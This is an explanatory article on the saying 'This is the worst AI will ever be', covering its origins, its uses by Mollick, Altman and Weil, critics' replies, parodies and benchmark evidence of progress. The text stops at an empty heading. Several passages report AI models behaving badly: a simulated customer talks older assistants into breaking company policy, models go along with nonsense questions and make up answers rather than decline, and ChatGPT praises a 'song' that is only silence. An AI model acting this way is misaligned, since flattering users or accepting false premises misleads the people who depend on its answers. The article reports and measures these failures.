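# "This is the worst AI will ever be": the saying, its use and its critics

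## What does the saying mean, and who spread it?

"This is the worst AI will ever be" has been a stock reply to complaints about artificial intelligence since about 2023. Typically, someone posts an AI-generated picture of a hand with six fingers, or a screenshot of a chatbot citing a court case that never took place, and someone else responds with the saying. The person responding doesn't dispute the flaw, but predicts that AI systems will only improve and the flaw will soon be gone, so there is little sense in judging the technology by it.

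People phrase it in several ways. "The worst AI will ever be" concerns the technology as a whole. "The worst AI you will ever use" concerns one person's experience of it, which depends on what that person can get hold of and afford as well as on what exists. Suppose a company moves its free users to a cheaper, weaker system tomorrow. For them "the worst you will ever use" turns out false, while "the worst AI will ever be" may still hold. (Strictly, an AI that never changed again would be both the worst and the best that anyone ever used. Nobody says it to mean that.)

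### Models and products

That difference rests on another, between a model and a product. A model is the trained system itself, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the system produces useful text or pictures. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is a model. A product is what a user gets, which is a model plus its settings, price, limits, advertising and rules. The company can change any of these. ChatGPT is a product, and it has run on different models at different times and prices.

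Ethan Mollick, a management professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School and the writer most closely associated with the saying, described the confusion this caused. In *An Opinionated Guide to Which AI to Use*, first published in December 2023, Mollick (2024) wrote that the free version of ChatGPT ran on the older GPT-3.5, while subscribers paying $20 a month got GPT-4. Microsoft's search engine Bing offered GPT-4 for free, but only in its chat's "Creative" and "Precise" modes, not in the default mode, which was by far the most popular. When Mollick asked audiences which models they had tried, almost everyone raised a hand for free ChatGPT and almost no one did for GPT-4. Many people were therefore forming their view of "AI" from a model that its maker had already surpassed.

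The product could also get worse while the model stayed the same. In the same weeks, OpenAI had stopped selling new subscriptions, ChatGPT was having frequent outages, and Microsoft had given GPT-4 extra commands and limits in Bing that Mollick thought could make it more erratic.

A frontier model is one of the most capable models available at a given time. In Knowledge at Wharton's *How does AI impact education*, an interview from around the end of October 2023, Mollick counted three: GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, and the model behind Google's chatbot Bard, which he considered underpowered. He said that when he described what AI could do, he was almost always talking about frontier models. Someone complaining about a free chatbot and someone defending AI on the basis of frontier models may therefore be describing different systems. Describing AI systems has since come to require more terms.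 In *A Guide to Which AI to Use in the Agentic Era*, his eighth such guide since ChatGPT came out, Mollick asks readers in 2026 to consider models, apps and "harnesses". A harness is the software through which a model uses tools and carries out tasks.

### Mollick's rule

The best-known form of the saying is a piece of advice from Mollick's *Co-Intelligence* (2024), a book for general readers on living and working with AI. The blogger jarango, in *Reading Notes*, summarises the book's four rules as trying AI on all sorts of tasks, supervising it as "the human in the loop", treating it like a person while telling it what kind of person it is, and assuming that this is the worst AI you'll ever use. Mollick calls the last idea a conclusion that is "hard for a lot of us to grasp", in a passage quoted in Lynch Insights' *Co-Intelligence*, a page of excerpts from the book.

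The important word is "assume". Suppose a teacher tries an AI tutor and finds it clumsy. Under the rule as parmsam's *Worst AI Principle* reads it, the teacher should still consider tutoring something AI might do, plan lessons in which a person checks the tutor's work at set points, and hand over more of the work as the models improve. *Worst AI Principle* also draws a conclusion that boosters mention less often: if AI keeps getting better, human judgement, taste and expert knowledge become more valuable, so people should keep acquiring them. Big Think's shorter, practical version is that whatever AI already does well for you will probably improve, and any failure is worth another look.

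Mollick had given much the same advice in *What people ask me most*, a question-and-answer post in his newsletter, One Useful Thing, from autumn 2023. When AI fails at something, he first suggests doubting the test, since better instructions, another tool or another model may be enough. He had found that AI struggled to fill in crosswords, but a little later the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan worked out a way to get GPT-4 to do it. If the task really is impossible for AI, Mollick suggests waiting a few months and trying again when a new model comes out.

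Read this way, the rule takes little effort to follow and does little harm if it is wrong. Somebody who retries a failed task in six months and finds it still fails has lost an afternoon. Following the rule doesn't mean accepting bad output in the meantime, since it is one of a set that includes the instruction to keep a human checking.

The saying does assume that AI is likely to improve, and Mollick thought it was. His book sketches four futures: AI stays about where it is, improves steadily, improves exponentially, or becomes sentient, with the danger to humanity that people usually associate with that idea. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reported that he considered the first and last unlikely and wanted readers to focus on the middle two. He had explained why in his writing the previous year. Models were improving as companies made them larger and used more data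 and computing power. Researchers were also learning to make small models perform like big ones, and every major AI company was training a successor to its current product. Some people expected good training text to run out, perhaps as early as 2026, but Mollick noted that many computer scientists did not see this as a lasting problem and proposed remedies such as training on text that AI itself produces. According to Big Think, he estimated that AI's capability doubles every five to nine months.

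His reasons support only the claim that AI was unlikely to stall within the next couple of years, which is the period that matters to somebody deciding whether to try a task again. They don't show that AI cannot stall, and he didn't say they did. He expected technical, economic or regulatory limits to slow the advance at some point.

### How far back it goes

Mollick had been using the line for most of a year before the book appeared. The earliest dated use is in a podcast interview, McKinsey Global Institute's *Forward Thinking on the brave new world of generative AI*, which the podcast directory Metacast (2023) dates to 31 May 2023. When the host, Michael Chui, asked how the technology would develop, Mollick answered that technologies tend to follow an S-curve, with slow progress at first, then a steep climb, then a levelling off. He thought AI was on the steep part, where nobody can tell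 when the levelling off will come.

He then offered three scenarios. Regulation or a pause might halt development, "in which case this is the best AI we're ever going to use"; AI might get much better, perhaps ten times; or it might outsmart humanity altogether. He concluded that "either way" today's AI was likely the worst his listeners would ever use. The first scenario doesn't fit that conclusion, at least in the sense he intended, unless "likely" is read as allowing for the exception.

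In the autumn newsletter post, Mollick says he has no idea how good AI will get and suspects nobody else does either. A paragraph later, he says the one thing he knows "for sure" is that today's AI is "the worst AI you are ever going to use". The two statements are mostly compatible, because he bases the second on his view that at least one more major round of advances was on its way, "and likely many more". One more round is enough to make today's model second-best, but not to justify the word "ever". A commenter on the post noticed this problem. After praising the sentence, the commenter warned of "hidden valleys of performance loss" and added that the same might not be true in the future.

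By December 2023 the saying had lost its earlier qualification. A guide to choosing an AI, which the programmer and blogger Willison had quoted by the 10th of that month, ends by reminding readers that the AIs in it "are the worst you will ever use" and telling them to start experimenting now.

No dated use from 2022 has come to light, and Mollick did not present the line in the interview as his own coinage, so there is no sound basis for naming an inventor. Several people could have come up with it separately. The idea is older than the chatbots. For decades, computer buyers could have said the same of their machines because of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Mollick brought up Moore's law himself in the May interview, though to make a less comforting point. He had once interviewed Gordon Moore, the engineer behind it,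 who was right that chips would keep improving but had expected much of the early growth to come from bubble memory, which did not work out. Progress ran a little slower than Moore had forecast, then picked up because ordinary silicon chips turned out better than he had expected.

### Altman and Weil

A month after Mollick's book came out, a more powerful speaker, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, used the saying in a discussion about money. He was appearing at a Stanford University seminar for aspiring entrepreneurs, and the university published the recording on 1 May 2024 as Stanford eCorner's *The Possibilities of AI* (2024). The interviewer, the Stanford lecturer Ravi Belani, had heard that GPT-3 cost $100 million and GPT-4 $400 million, and asked whether the cost would keep growing with each new model. Altman said that it would, and that it would probably keep multiplying. He said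 somebody more business-minded at OpenAI was no doubt worrying about it, but he wasn't. Belani replied that ChatGPT and the other models were phenomenal, but that OpenAI had burned through $520 million in a year, and asked whether Altman was concerned about where the revenue would come from.

Altman first declined the compliment, saying that ChatGPT was "mildly embarrassing at best" and that GPT-4 was by a wide margin "the dumbest model any of you will ever, ever have to use again". He then defended OpenAI's policy of iterative deployment, which means releasing imperfect systems early and improving them in public. The alternative, he said, was to build human-level general intelligence in a basement while the world walked along blindfolded. He argued that people dislike being surprised by AI, and that early releases give them and their institutions time to adapt. Returning to the money, he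 said he did not care whether the company burned 500 million, 5 billion or 50 billion dollars a year, so long as it could pay its bills and would eventually create far more value than it had spent.

In that answer, Altman used the forecast to explain why a company should ship a product that embarrassed its own chief executive, and why the losses were worth bearing, whereas Mollick's rule was meant to get people to retry things. Altman was also much surer. Later in the same talk he said that people could know "with a high degree of scientific certainty" that GPT-5 would be a lot smarter than GPT-4, and he expected the same of GPT-6. His claim that nobody would *have to* use anything as dumb as GPT-4 again is about what will be available, so somebody might still end up with less because of price or choice. Stanford also issued the exchange as a short clip, *Is Developing AI Worth the Money?*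 (2024), so that people could share the remark without the rest of the hour-long talk.

Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, turned the idea into advice for people who build software. In the 2025 Lenny's Newsletter interview *OpenAI’s CPO on how AI changes must-have skills, moats, coding, startup playbooks*, he said today's models are "the worst you'll ever use for the rest of your life". The policy that follows from this is called model maximalism. Suppose a start-up's product depends on a model that gets a certain task right only some of the time. The start-up can write a lot of extra code, called scaffolding, to catch and correct the errors, or it can build the product as if the model could nearly do the task already and count on the next model to close the gap. Weil recommends the second course because the scaffolding is likely to be useless by the time it is finished. OpenAI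 had been releasing new models every six to nine months, and with its "o-series" of reasoning models the interval had shrunk to three or four. Costs were also falling by orders of magnitude.

This bet puts more at stake than Mollick's lost afternoon, because a start-up that builds for an ability that arrives two years late may have closed by then. Weil's own advice offers part of the protection, and it means that even a model maximalist has to keep a careful record of what the model gets wrong today. In the same interview, he says that writing good evals (structured tests of how well a model does a particular job) is becoming a core skill for product managers, because a product built on a model that is right 60 per cent of the time has to look different from one built on a model that is right 99.95 per cent of the time.

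### From rule to retort

People mostly use the saying on its own, as a retort, in comment threads under AI pictures, chatbot blunders and clips such as the grotesque 2023 AI video of the actor Will Smith eating spaghetti. These threads are a poor historical record, but dated interviews and posts do show how the habit formed, because in several of them someone raises a complaint and is told that AI will improve.

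Mollick did this with some care in the May 2023 interview. Chui asked why a business should use a system that was neither reliable nor explainable. Mollick replied that people are neither, and businesses employ them. He cited a paper that had tested several models on a neurosurgery exam and found that the rate of hallucinations, the false statements that a model presents as fact, was 44 per cent for Bard, 22 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 2 per cent for GPT-4. But he added that GPT-4 called for the same caution as an employee, whose report you would read before it went to a client. He also described the attitude he was arguing against, which was that of clever people who give up on AI after ten minutes because it gave them one wrong answer.

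Two months later, Mollick (2023) was blunter. In *On holding back the strange AI tide*, he told teachers that whatever they believed about the quality of AI work from the semester before was "probably now wrong". He was making the same argument as the retort, though not yet in its wording, that a teacher's complaint may have been fair when it was formed but was now out of date. Mollick also had current evidence. He had given Claude 2 the entire text of his last book, asked for a report, a critique and an application to a business idea, and found few errors in the results. When Altman answered Belani at Stanford the following spring, he had no such evidence to show, because the better models he was promising did not exist yet.

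As other people repeated the line, it also changed from an instruction about how to plan into a statement of fact about the future. Analytics Vidhya's *Co-intelligence*, a summary of Mollick's rules for data scientists, drops "Assume" from the last rule and describes today's models as "the worst AIs we will see for the rest of our life". It also notes the similarity to what Altman had said. The College Board, the American body that runs the SAT, made a similar change when Mollick appeared on its podcast. Its *AI Scholar Ethan Mollick on the Future of Learning with Jeremy Singer* opens a list of his insights with "This is the worst AI you'll ever use" and explains that capabilities "are only going up from here". A reader who knows the line only in that form has no reason to connect it with retrying a failed task, or with the companion rule about checking the AI's work.

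## Does it answer the complaint?

Suppose an accountant complains that a chatbot keeps getting tax rates wrong, and a friend replies that this is the worst AI will ever be. Before the accountant can drop the complaint, several things have to be true:

1. Later AI will be at least as good as today's.
2. The accountant will get the later AI, at a price the accountant can afford.
3. Tax rates are among the things it gets better at.
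4. It gets good enough at them to rely on.
5. It does so soon enough to matter to this accountant.

The saying covers only the first item. The friend probably assumes the others, and they are often true, but any of them can be false while AI as a whole keeps improving.

The gap in access that Mollick noticed in 2023 between paying users and everyone else, for example, still mattered in 2026. That year the technology analyst Benedict Evans, in remarks that Willison collected, discussed advertising as a way to give the most powerful models to the 90 per cent or more of ChatGPT users who don't pay.

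Whether a particular flaw is among the things that improve depends partly on how AI advances. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, distinguish abrupt surges on small sets of tasks from gains that are continuous and broad, and are testing for both with workers' evaluations of AI on more than 3,000 work tasks. If progress comes as a rising tide, the accountant's tax rates will probably improve along with everything else. If it comes in waves, they might have to wait a long time for theirs. Odd gaps can also survive a lot of general progress. In Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks*, a 2026 article about tests that AI has outgrown, the writer mentions a favourite question from an old set of school maths problems that GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly got wrong. (It is something of a trick question, and people get it wrong too.)

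### Two error rates

An invented example shows why the size of the improvement matters. Two tools read invoices, and at first each makes a mistake on 10 per cent of them. Tool A's error rate halves every year. Tool B's falls towards a floor of 4 per cent, with the part above the floor halving every year. After *n* years, A's error rate is 10/2ⁿ per cent and B's is 4 + 6/2ⁿ per cent.

| | Now | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
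|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 1.25% | 0.625% |
| Tool B | 10% | 7% | 5.5% | 4.75% | 4.375% |

The saying is true of both tools, since neither will ever again be as bad as it is now. But a firm that needs an error rate under 1 per cent can use A only in year 4 and can never use B. A firm that can accept 6 per cent can use A after one year and B after two. So the same reply about the same tool can be good advice for one customer and useless to another.

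It is also hard to tell early on which kind of tool one has. After a year, both have improved a lot, and B's maker could truthfully advertise 30 per cent fewer errors. Over the next three years, B's yearly reduction shrinks to about 21, 14 and 8 per cent, while A's stays at 50. Anyone who wants to know whether a flaw is going away should therefore check whether the proportional gains are staying steady, as well as whether the latest version beats the one before.

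### What kind of complaint is it?

Some complaints are themselves forecasts. In *AI isn't useless. But is it worth it?*, an essay from spring 2024, Molly White wrote that AI-generated video inevitably drifts towards the uncanny and that the technology seemed unlikely ever to overcome this, because it produces likely images without any understanding behind them. The saying is relevant here because a strange-looking clip from 2024 is weak evidence about the clips of 2034, and anyone who says "never" needs a better reason than the clip. White did give one, which amounts to claiming that video has a floor like tool B's. The saying doesn't rebut that claim, because tool B keeps improving too. A booster would have to explain why video has no such floor. Such claims still deserve some suspicion, because many of the sceptics' forecasts have failed. Dan Luu, in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*,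 discusses the habit of calling something impossible when it is already happening.

The saying is a much weaker answer to complaints about tools that people already rely on. 404 Media's *Watch an AI-Generated Recruiter Make a Job Interview Even Worse* reports on a job applicant, Ken, who filmed an AI interviewer glitching on the phrase "vertical bar pilates". A better interviewer next year won't help Ken with that interview. The stakes are higher in the courts and the police. In *AI optimism is a class privilege*, the web developer Josh Collinsworth (2025) objects that the justice system already uses AI, from facial recognition to office work. He considers its error rate unacceptable there and says people have little or no way to inspect or appeal the results.

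If anything, the forecast is a reason for a court to wait. If next year's system will be far better, waiting a year does relatively little harm, while relying on this year's means accepting errors that should soon be avoidable. Mollick's rule avoids this difficulty because it has a person check the AI's work.

A booster can answer a complaint about a current tool by showing that the improvement has already happened. In a 2026 post, Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company, told critics that the tools they had mocked six months earlier weren't the ones in use by then. He described telling an AI what he wanted, leaving his computer for four hours and coming back to finished work that needed no corrections. Because this claim is about the present, a critic can check it by trying the current tool. Techdirt's *If You’re Going To Defend AI And Whine About Its Critics* recommends Shumer's post but says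 AI's harms remain.

Many of those harms don't depend on bad output. White objects that AI companies take training data from almost any source, regardless of copyright or consent, and that the industry relies on terribly paid contractors, some of whom suffer psychological harm from the material they have to look at. An illustrator whose pictures were used for training without permission gains nothing when the imitations improve, and may lose more customers to them.

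AI's flaws can protect people who lose work to it. Willison (2025) linked to accounts that the journalist Brian Merchant had gathered from 12 professional copywriters whose careers AI writing tools had devastated. One described going from feeling valued to editing what the AI had written. A client who finds the AI's copy poor has a reason to go back to the copywriter, but loses that reason once the copy is good. Collinsworth expects the technology and its costs to keep improving, but thinks many of the harms "would just as likely be intensified by greater speed, efficiency, and affordability". In his view, a worker who becomes twice as productive gets twice the workload rather than twice the pay or half the hours, probably because a colleague has just lost their job.

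Progress does bear on part of White's case, though. She asks in her title whether AI is worth it, and answers that a "kind of useful" tool can't justify so much harm. If the tool becomes extremely useful, the benefits could outweigh the harm. Collinsworth's objection is harder to answer this way, because it is about who benefits and who loses. A programmer's extra free afternoon doesn't help the copywriter unless somebody arranges for the programmer, or the AI company, to share the gains.

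People often make several of these complaints at once. If somebody calls an AI picture ugly and stolen, the saying addresses only the ugliness.

### Better answers and right answers

Evans makes the most careful argument against the saying's usefulness in *Are better models better?*, a January 2025 essay. For some tasks, he writes, better is a matter of degree. Later versions of the image generator Midjourney make better pictures than earlier ones, and a user can easily spot and fix errors in a draft email. For other tasks, an answer is either right or wrong, and a user who isn't an expert can't tell which without redoing the work.

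As an example, Evans asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, how many people worked as elevator operators in the United States in 1980. The census figure is 21,982. The first answer was specific, gave no source and was wrong. Evans then directed the model to the census, gave it the PDF, told it where in the PDF to look and asked it to search the web, and it was wrong every time. It bothered him most that he could only know this by looking up the number himself. Paying for a better version might have made a right answer more likely, but he needed to be sure the answer was right. He wrote that, as far as anyone knew, errors of this kind were a basic property of the technology, whereas more engineering could obviously fix the iPhone's early lack of copy and paste.

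A month later, in *The Deep Research problem*, Evans took on the retort directly. He examined a sample report on OpenAI's web page for Deep Research, a product that searches the web and writes up what it finds. One table in the report put iPhones at 69 per cent of Japan's smartphones and Android phones at 31 per cent. Evans traced one of the table's two sources to the research firm Kantar, whose figures were nearly the reverse, 36 per cent and 63 per cent. (A Japanese regulator's survey had 47 and 53.) He wrote that the obvious response was that the models keep getting better, but that a model that got 91 per cent of the table right instead of 85 per cent wouldn't help him. He still couldn't trust the table, and checking every number would take as long as compiling it.

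Arithmetic supports Evans up to a point. Suppose a table has 20 figures and each has the same, independent chance of being right. At 85 per cent per figure, the whole table is right about 4 per cent of the time, and at 91 per cent, about 15 per cent of the time, so the user has to check it either way. At 99 per cent per figure, the whole table is right about 82 per cent of the time, and at 99.99 per cent, 99.8 per cent. A user doesn't need 100 per cent, which Evans says would be a change in the nature of these systems. People already rely on tables compiled by other people, and those contain errors too. Evans also allows that models might converge on being right 99.99 per cent of the time, in which case it wouldn't necessarily matter whether they understood anything.

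The best reply to Evans from later progress is that checking became easier. Within months of Evans's essays, Willison wrote that "AI assisted search-based research actually works now", after wanting such a feature for two and a half years. In September 2025 he gave examples from ChatGPT with search, which he called his "Research Goblin". It worked out that Heathrow airport had replaced its bouncy rubber moving walkways between 2014 and 2018, and it took 64 seconds to identify a building from a poor photograph taken through a train window. If a model links to the page it found, the user can check the answer by opening that page, which is quicker than doing the whole search. That weakens Evans's point that he had to repeat all the work, even if the model still makes mistakes.

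But a rough date for a walkway is easier to get right than an exact number in an old government table. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a test from the software company Databricks, is closer to what Evans was trying to do. It has 133 questions about nearly a century of US Treasury bulletins, which contain 89,000 pages and more than 26 million numbers. In March 2026, agents running frontier models averaged 34.1 per cent. Parsewise, a company that sells a competing document tool, lists much higher later scores of 57.90 per cent for Claude Fable 5 and 52.63 per cent for GPT-5.5. It also disputes 15 of the official answers, so some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the test. The comparison isn't exact, since the March figure is an average over several systems, and many of the questions are harder than Evans's because they require reasoning across several documents. Even so, the scores suggest that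 models have improved fast on the kind of task he complained about, and that an analyst using the later ones would still have had to check the numbers.

### When is it good enough?

Evans's analyst gets nothing from an improvement unless it makes the AI reliable. Other users get little from improvement because the AI they have already does the job. *When will language models be good enough?* (Raffel, 2026) starts with a story about aeroplanes, taken from a talk by Maciej Cegłowski. In the mid-1960s aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, and Boeing treated the 747 as secondary to the supersonic airliner it was developing. About 60 years later, airliners still look much like the 747. Engineers could build faster ones, but halving the time it took to cross the Atlantic wasn't worth the cost and the noise.

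Colin Raffel, an AI researcher, wonders whether language models will go the same way. He cites Epoch AI's estimates that the cost of training a frontier model grows about fivefold a year, while the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves roughly every eight months. At that rate, matching last year's best model takes little more than a third of the computing power it took then. Raffel reports that recent open-weights models, which anyone can download, can already do useful programming on ordinary home computers if set up well.

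He also gives an example of a model with more ability than the job needed. Willison had asked Claude Fable to fix a small visual bug in an app. The model built an entire system for running the app and taking screenshots, then changed two lines of code. Raffel thinks a weaker model with the right tools would have done the job better. He asks whether a model has to be able to solve open problems in mathematics to provide a taco recipe.

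The saying may be true but hardly matter to the taco cook. Raffel's argument is weaker for tasks that nobody gives to AI yet. He says he finds it hard to imagine groundbreaking benefits from better models where they already help a lot, but people are often bad at imagining what they would do with a better tool. He would rather make good-enough models smaller, which would also be an improvement for anyone whose complaint is about price. It would do less for the firm that needs an error rate below 1 per cent on its invoices.

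### Parodies

Few parodies of the saying can be dated, and none of the known dated ones applies its exact wording to another failing product. Mockery of the reasoning around it is more common. *How to argue with an AI booster*, published in 2025 in the critic Ed Zitron's newsletter *Where's Your Ed At*, reduced the boosters' case to the idea that you must get on board now because one day AI will be so good that you'll feel stupid for having doubted it. The joke is aimed at the vague timing of "soon enough". Zitron tells readers to interrupt any sentence that begins "AI will", ask for a date, and call the booster when that date arrives.

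*Slopworld 2035*, a satirical story on the Effective Altruism Forum, is about who suffers while people wait for AI to improve. A firm called Vastum uses AI to design blocks of flats and loses money on them, but assures investors that it will make a profit once the AI gets better. The investors can afford to wait, while a housing shortage leaves the tenants little choice but to live in ugly, crumbling flats and pay for the repairs.

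An undated comic, *This is how you all fucking sound*, mocks a related line, "AI is already here, there's no going back". A smug man in a sideways cap says it in front of a polluting data centre, and other smug men then say the same about smoking in restaurants, child labour and the Atlantic slave trade. People objected to all three and changed the law. The comic criticises the conclusion that objecting to something is pointless because it is coming or already here.

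In a spoof video that Fortune (2026) covered that March, the forecast comes true and AI has improved as much as its boosters could want. The video, made by the Belgian agency AiCandy, shows aged AI versions of Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Jeff Bezos looking back from a future in which almost 80 per cent of people had lost their jobs by 2030.

### The same forecast as a warning

People who worry about the dangers of AI often start from the same forecast. Mollick's earliest dated use of the line is from May 2023. That month, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped lay the groundwork for modern AI, told the BBC that given the rate of progress he expected things to get better quite fast, "so we need to worry about that" (Fortune, 2023). Collinsworth makes the same point about school bullies, who can already use AI to make fake videos of a classmate and will have better tools in a few years.

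"Worst" in the saying means least capable, and the least capable AI may also be the least dangerous. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that current systems aren't capable of causing humanity to lose control. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, an alignment science lead at Anthropic, also wrote that the risk from current models was low. But TechSpot reports that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, because he was worried about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for keeping such a system's goals in line with human ones.

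The forecast alone doesn't establish the warning either, because AI could become far more capable and remain under control. Hinton has put the risk at 10 to 20 per cent, but he says anyone who estimates such probabilities is making a wild guess. Still, a booster who excuses today's mistakes because they are sure AI will improve rapidly can't also dismiss Hubinger's worry on the grounds that today's AI makes so many mistakes.

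## Were the flaws people complained about fixed?

On 23 March 2023, the Reddit user chaindrop posted the video of Will Smith eating spaghetti. It was made with ModelScope, an early text-to-video model, and showed a misshapen Smith cramming wads of pasta into his mouth with his hands. Someone reposted it on Twitter four days later, and by the end of the month it had 4.9 million views there, according to Know Your Meme's *AI Will Smith Eating Spaghetti*.

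People soon wanted to see newer models try the same prompt. When OpenAI announced its video model Sora in February 2024, a user on X challenged Sam Altman to post Sora's version and complained that "His silence is deafening". Smith posted a joke version on 19 February. It opens with the 2023 footage, captioned "AI video 1 year ago", then cuts to the real Smith eating platefuls of pasta, captioned "AI now". Fear, in *I wish the latest traumatic Will Smith spaghetti video was AI*, reports that some viewers took the real footage for AI and found it frightening. Fear didn't think Sora could make anything so realistic yet, so the joke is better evidence of what people expected from AI video than of what it could do.

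Two years later, the models had mostly fixed the flaws people joked about. TechRadar's *Will Smith eating spaghetti was peak AI chaos in 2023* describes a version from the model Kling 3.0 in which Smith eats with a child and holds a conversation, all from a single prompt. His face stays the same from frame to frame, the bowl no longer jumps about, and the spaghetti moves realistically. The clip comes from a Reddit compilation called "3 years of AI progress", whose creator had every reason to choose good examples. But the improvement isn't confined to this prompt. Luu writes that people now "shoot" quite a lot of footage with AI, and that this is upending the cheaper end of video work. Molly White's 2024 forecast that AI video would always drift towards the uncanny looks wrong for short scenes, though keeping a two-hour film coherent is a harder test.

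Image generators began to draw hands better at about the time the spaghetti video appeared. The wrong number of fingers had been one of the main ways to spot an AI picture, but in March 2023 Creative Bloq reported that version 5 of Midjourney could sometimes draw natural-looking hands. It still made plenty of mistakes, especially with people in the background.

Letter counting took longer to fix. In 2024 people mocked ChatGPT because it couldn't count the r's in "strawberry", which is hard for a model that handles text in chunks rather than letter by letter. In Sana's *Ethan Mollick*, a 2026 podcast interview, Mollick credits reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, with the fix. The fix isn't complete. VICE's *All the Times That AI Was Humiliated This Weekend* describes a 2026 video in which a user tricks ChatGPT into claiming that October, December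 and February contain the letter X. ChatGPT also praised the melody of a "new song" when the same user played it a few seconds of silence.

### Measured gains

Viral blunders are a poor measure of progress because people share the funniest failures and the most impressive fixes. Benchmarks at least test each new model on the same questions.

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies that rule to a new grid. François Chollet and colleagues (*ARC-AGI-2*, May 2025) reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 3 per cent. In November 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported a score of 95.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra. Chollet had expected this version to be much harder to game than the original. Kirgis (*AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb*, 2026) attributes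 much of the progress up to March 2026 to models getting better at perceiving images, so some of the early failures may have happened because models did not see the puzzle properly.

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to measuring what an employer would want to know. It gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. In *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), Mazeika and colleagues found that the best agent did this on 2.5 per cent of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. That is a large gain in about a year, but the model's work was still worse than a professional's on most projects.

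Some of the sillier failures have been disappearing too. SimpleBench tests common sense, for instance by asking how many ice cubes would be left after three minutes in a frying pan. Strong high-school students get about 75 per cent. OpenAI's o1, which could do graduate-level mathematics, got about half that, but by March 2026 the best models had roughly reached the human level. Kirgis also ran a simulated customer-service desk where a second model, playing the customer, tried to talk the assistant into breaking company policy. It easily fooled the older models but never the four newest. Kirgis points out that real customers would try other tricks.

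### Where progress was slower

We can't learn much from a benchmark about requests that its designers didn't think of. Arena, a website where people compare models, covers more of these requests because its users write their own. A user enters a prompt, gets answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one or marks both as bad. In *What Do Models Still Suck At?* (2026), Peter Gostev of Arena calculates the share of votes that were "both bad" in contests between the top 25 models. He leaves out weaker models because two of them would often disappoint people anyway.

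The rate was about 17 to 20 per cent before reasoning models arrived, about 12 per cent after o1 came out, and about 9 per cent in the latest period. It has roughly halved, while scores on ARC-AGI-2 have risen from near zero to near the maximum.

Users have reason to cast that vote only when both models give a bad answer, so the 9 per cent may understate how often a single model does. For two equally good models, the single-model rate would be 9 per cent if they always failed on the same prompts, and 30 per cent if their failures were unrelated, since 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The true rate is probably between the two, which is a lot of bad answers for someone using only one model.

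The rate fell by between 29 and 40 per cent at first, and then by 25 per cent. The smaller second fall isn't good evidence that the models are improving towards a floor, like the invoice tool, because the periods differ in length and the prompts keep changing. Somebody who asked for a limerick in 2023 may ask for a working computer game in 2026, and be harder to please. Gostev warns that harder requests can push dissatisfaction up even while the models improve.

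Improvement also varied widely between tasks. Dissatisfaction with mathematics started at about 25 to 27 per cent and fell a long way. On software requests from experts, it fell from 23.5 per cent in the second quarter of 2024 to 13 per cent in the first quarter of 2026. Results improved less on creative writing than on mathematics, and less on expert requests in medicine, finance and law than on those in quantitative fields. Gostev speculates that AI companies may have put less training effort into medicine, finance and law.

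AI is still weak at long fiction. In the Sana interview, Mollick calls it "terrible" because the prose is full of clichés, the voice is always the same and the plots don't work. He also says companies have trained the models to be too nice, so nothing bad ever happens to the characters. That last fault comes partly from the companies' choices about how their models should behave, and a more capable model might well share it. Mollick is much more positive about academic writing. He can give the latest models a folder of messy files he has gathered over a decade and get back a pretty good PhD-level thesis, though the topics they choose are still not very imaginative.

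Gostev similarly complains that the games he has tried to build with AI are incoherent, dull and too easy. He knows of no good benchmark for these flaws. A program can check a proof or run code thousands of times during training, but nobody has an equally quick and reliable way to check whether a novel is boring.

### Hallucination

Hallucination had not been solved by March 2026, although Kirgis recalls that Altman had said it would be. On the AA-Omniscience benchmark, which lets models decline to answer, more capable models tended to have higher hallucination rates, and GPT-5.4's rate was higher than GPT-5.2's. Mollick said the same year that hallucination rates had dropped, though not to zero.

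Both can be right, because the benchmark defines hallucination rate in an unusual way. It looks only at the questions a model doesn't get right, and measures how often the model answers those wrongly instead of declining. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, an older model gets 40 right and 30 wrong and declines 30, while a newer model gets 70 right and 21 wrong and declines 9. The older model's hallucination rate is 30 out of 60, or 50 per cent. The newer model's is 21 out of 30, or 70 per cent, even though it gave fewer wrong answers. A user would run into fewer errors with the newer model, but when it didn't know something, it would be more likely to make up an answer.

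Gostev found a related problem with his own test, BullshitBench, a set of about 155 nonsensical questions. One is about how much of the variation in how often a team releases software is due to its indentation style and how much to the length of its variable names. Anthropic's Sonnet replied, "You can't meaningfully measure this." Google's Gemini objected at first, then explained why both would be good indicators. The latest Claude models did best. The GPT and Gemini models that Gostev tested went along with the nonsense about half the time, and newer releases from OpenAI and Google weren't reliably better.

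Extra reasoning, which fixed the letter counting, sometimes made these results worse. Gostev read GPT-5.4's reasoning and found that the model would briefly question the premise, then spend many paragraphs trying to solve the problem anyway. He suspects that training has rewarded models heavily for solving tasks and too little for identifying tasks that shouldn't be solved. Kirgis also reports that reasoning seems to make hallucination worse.

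Kirgis and colleagues asked models to rate their confidence after each attempt at a set of reasoning and web-search questions. Older models were overconfident at every level, but the newest GPT and Claude models weren't. GPT-5.4 was underconfident, reporting 25 per cent confidence on answers that were right 75 per cent of the time. The same research found that models had become much more accurate but only a little more consistent when they repeated a task. These results date from early 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger models since, so the problem may have eased.

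### Forecasts of a standstill

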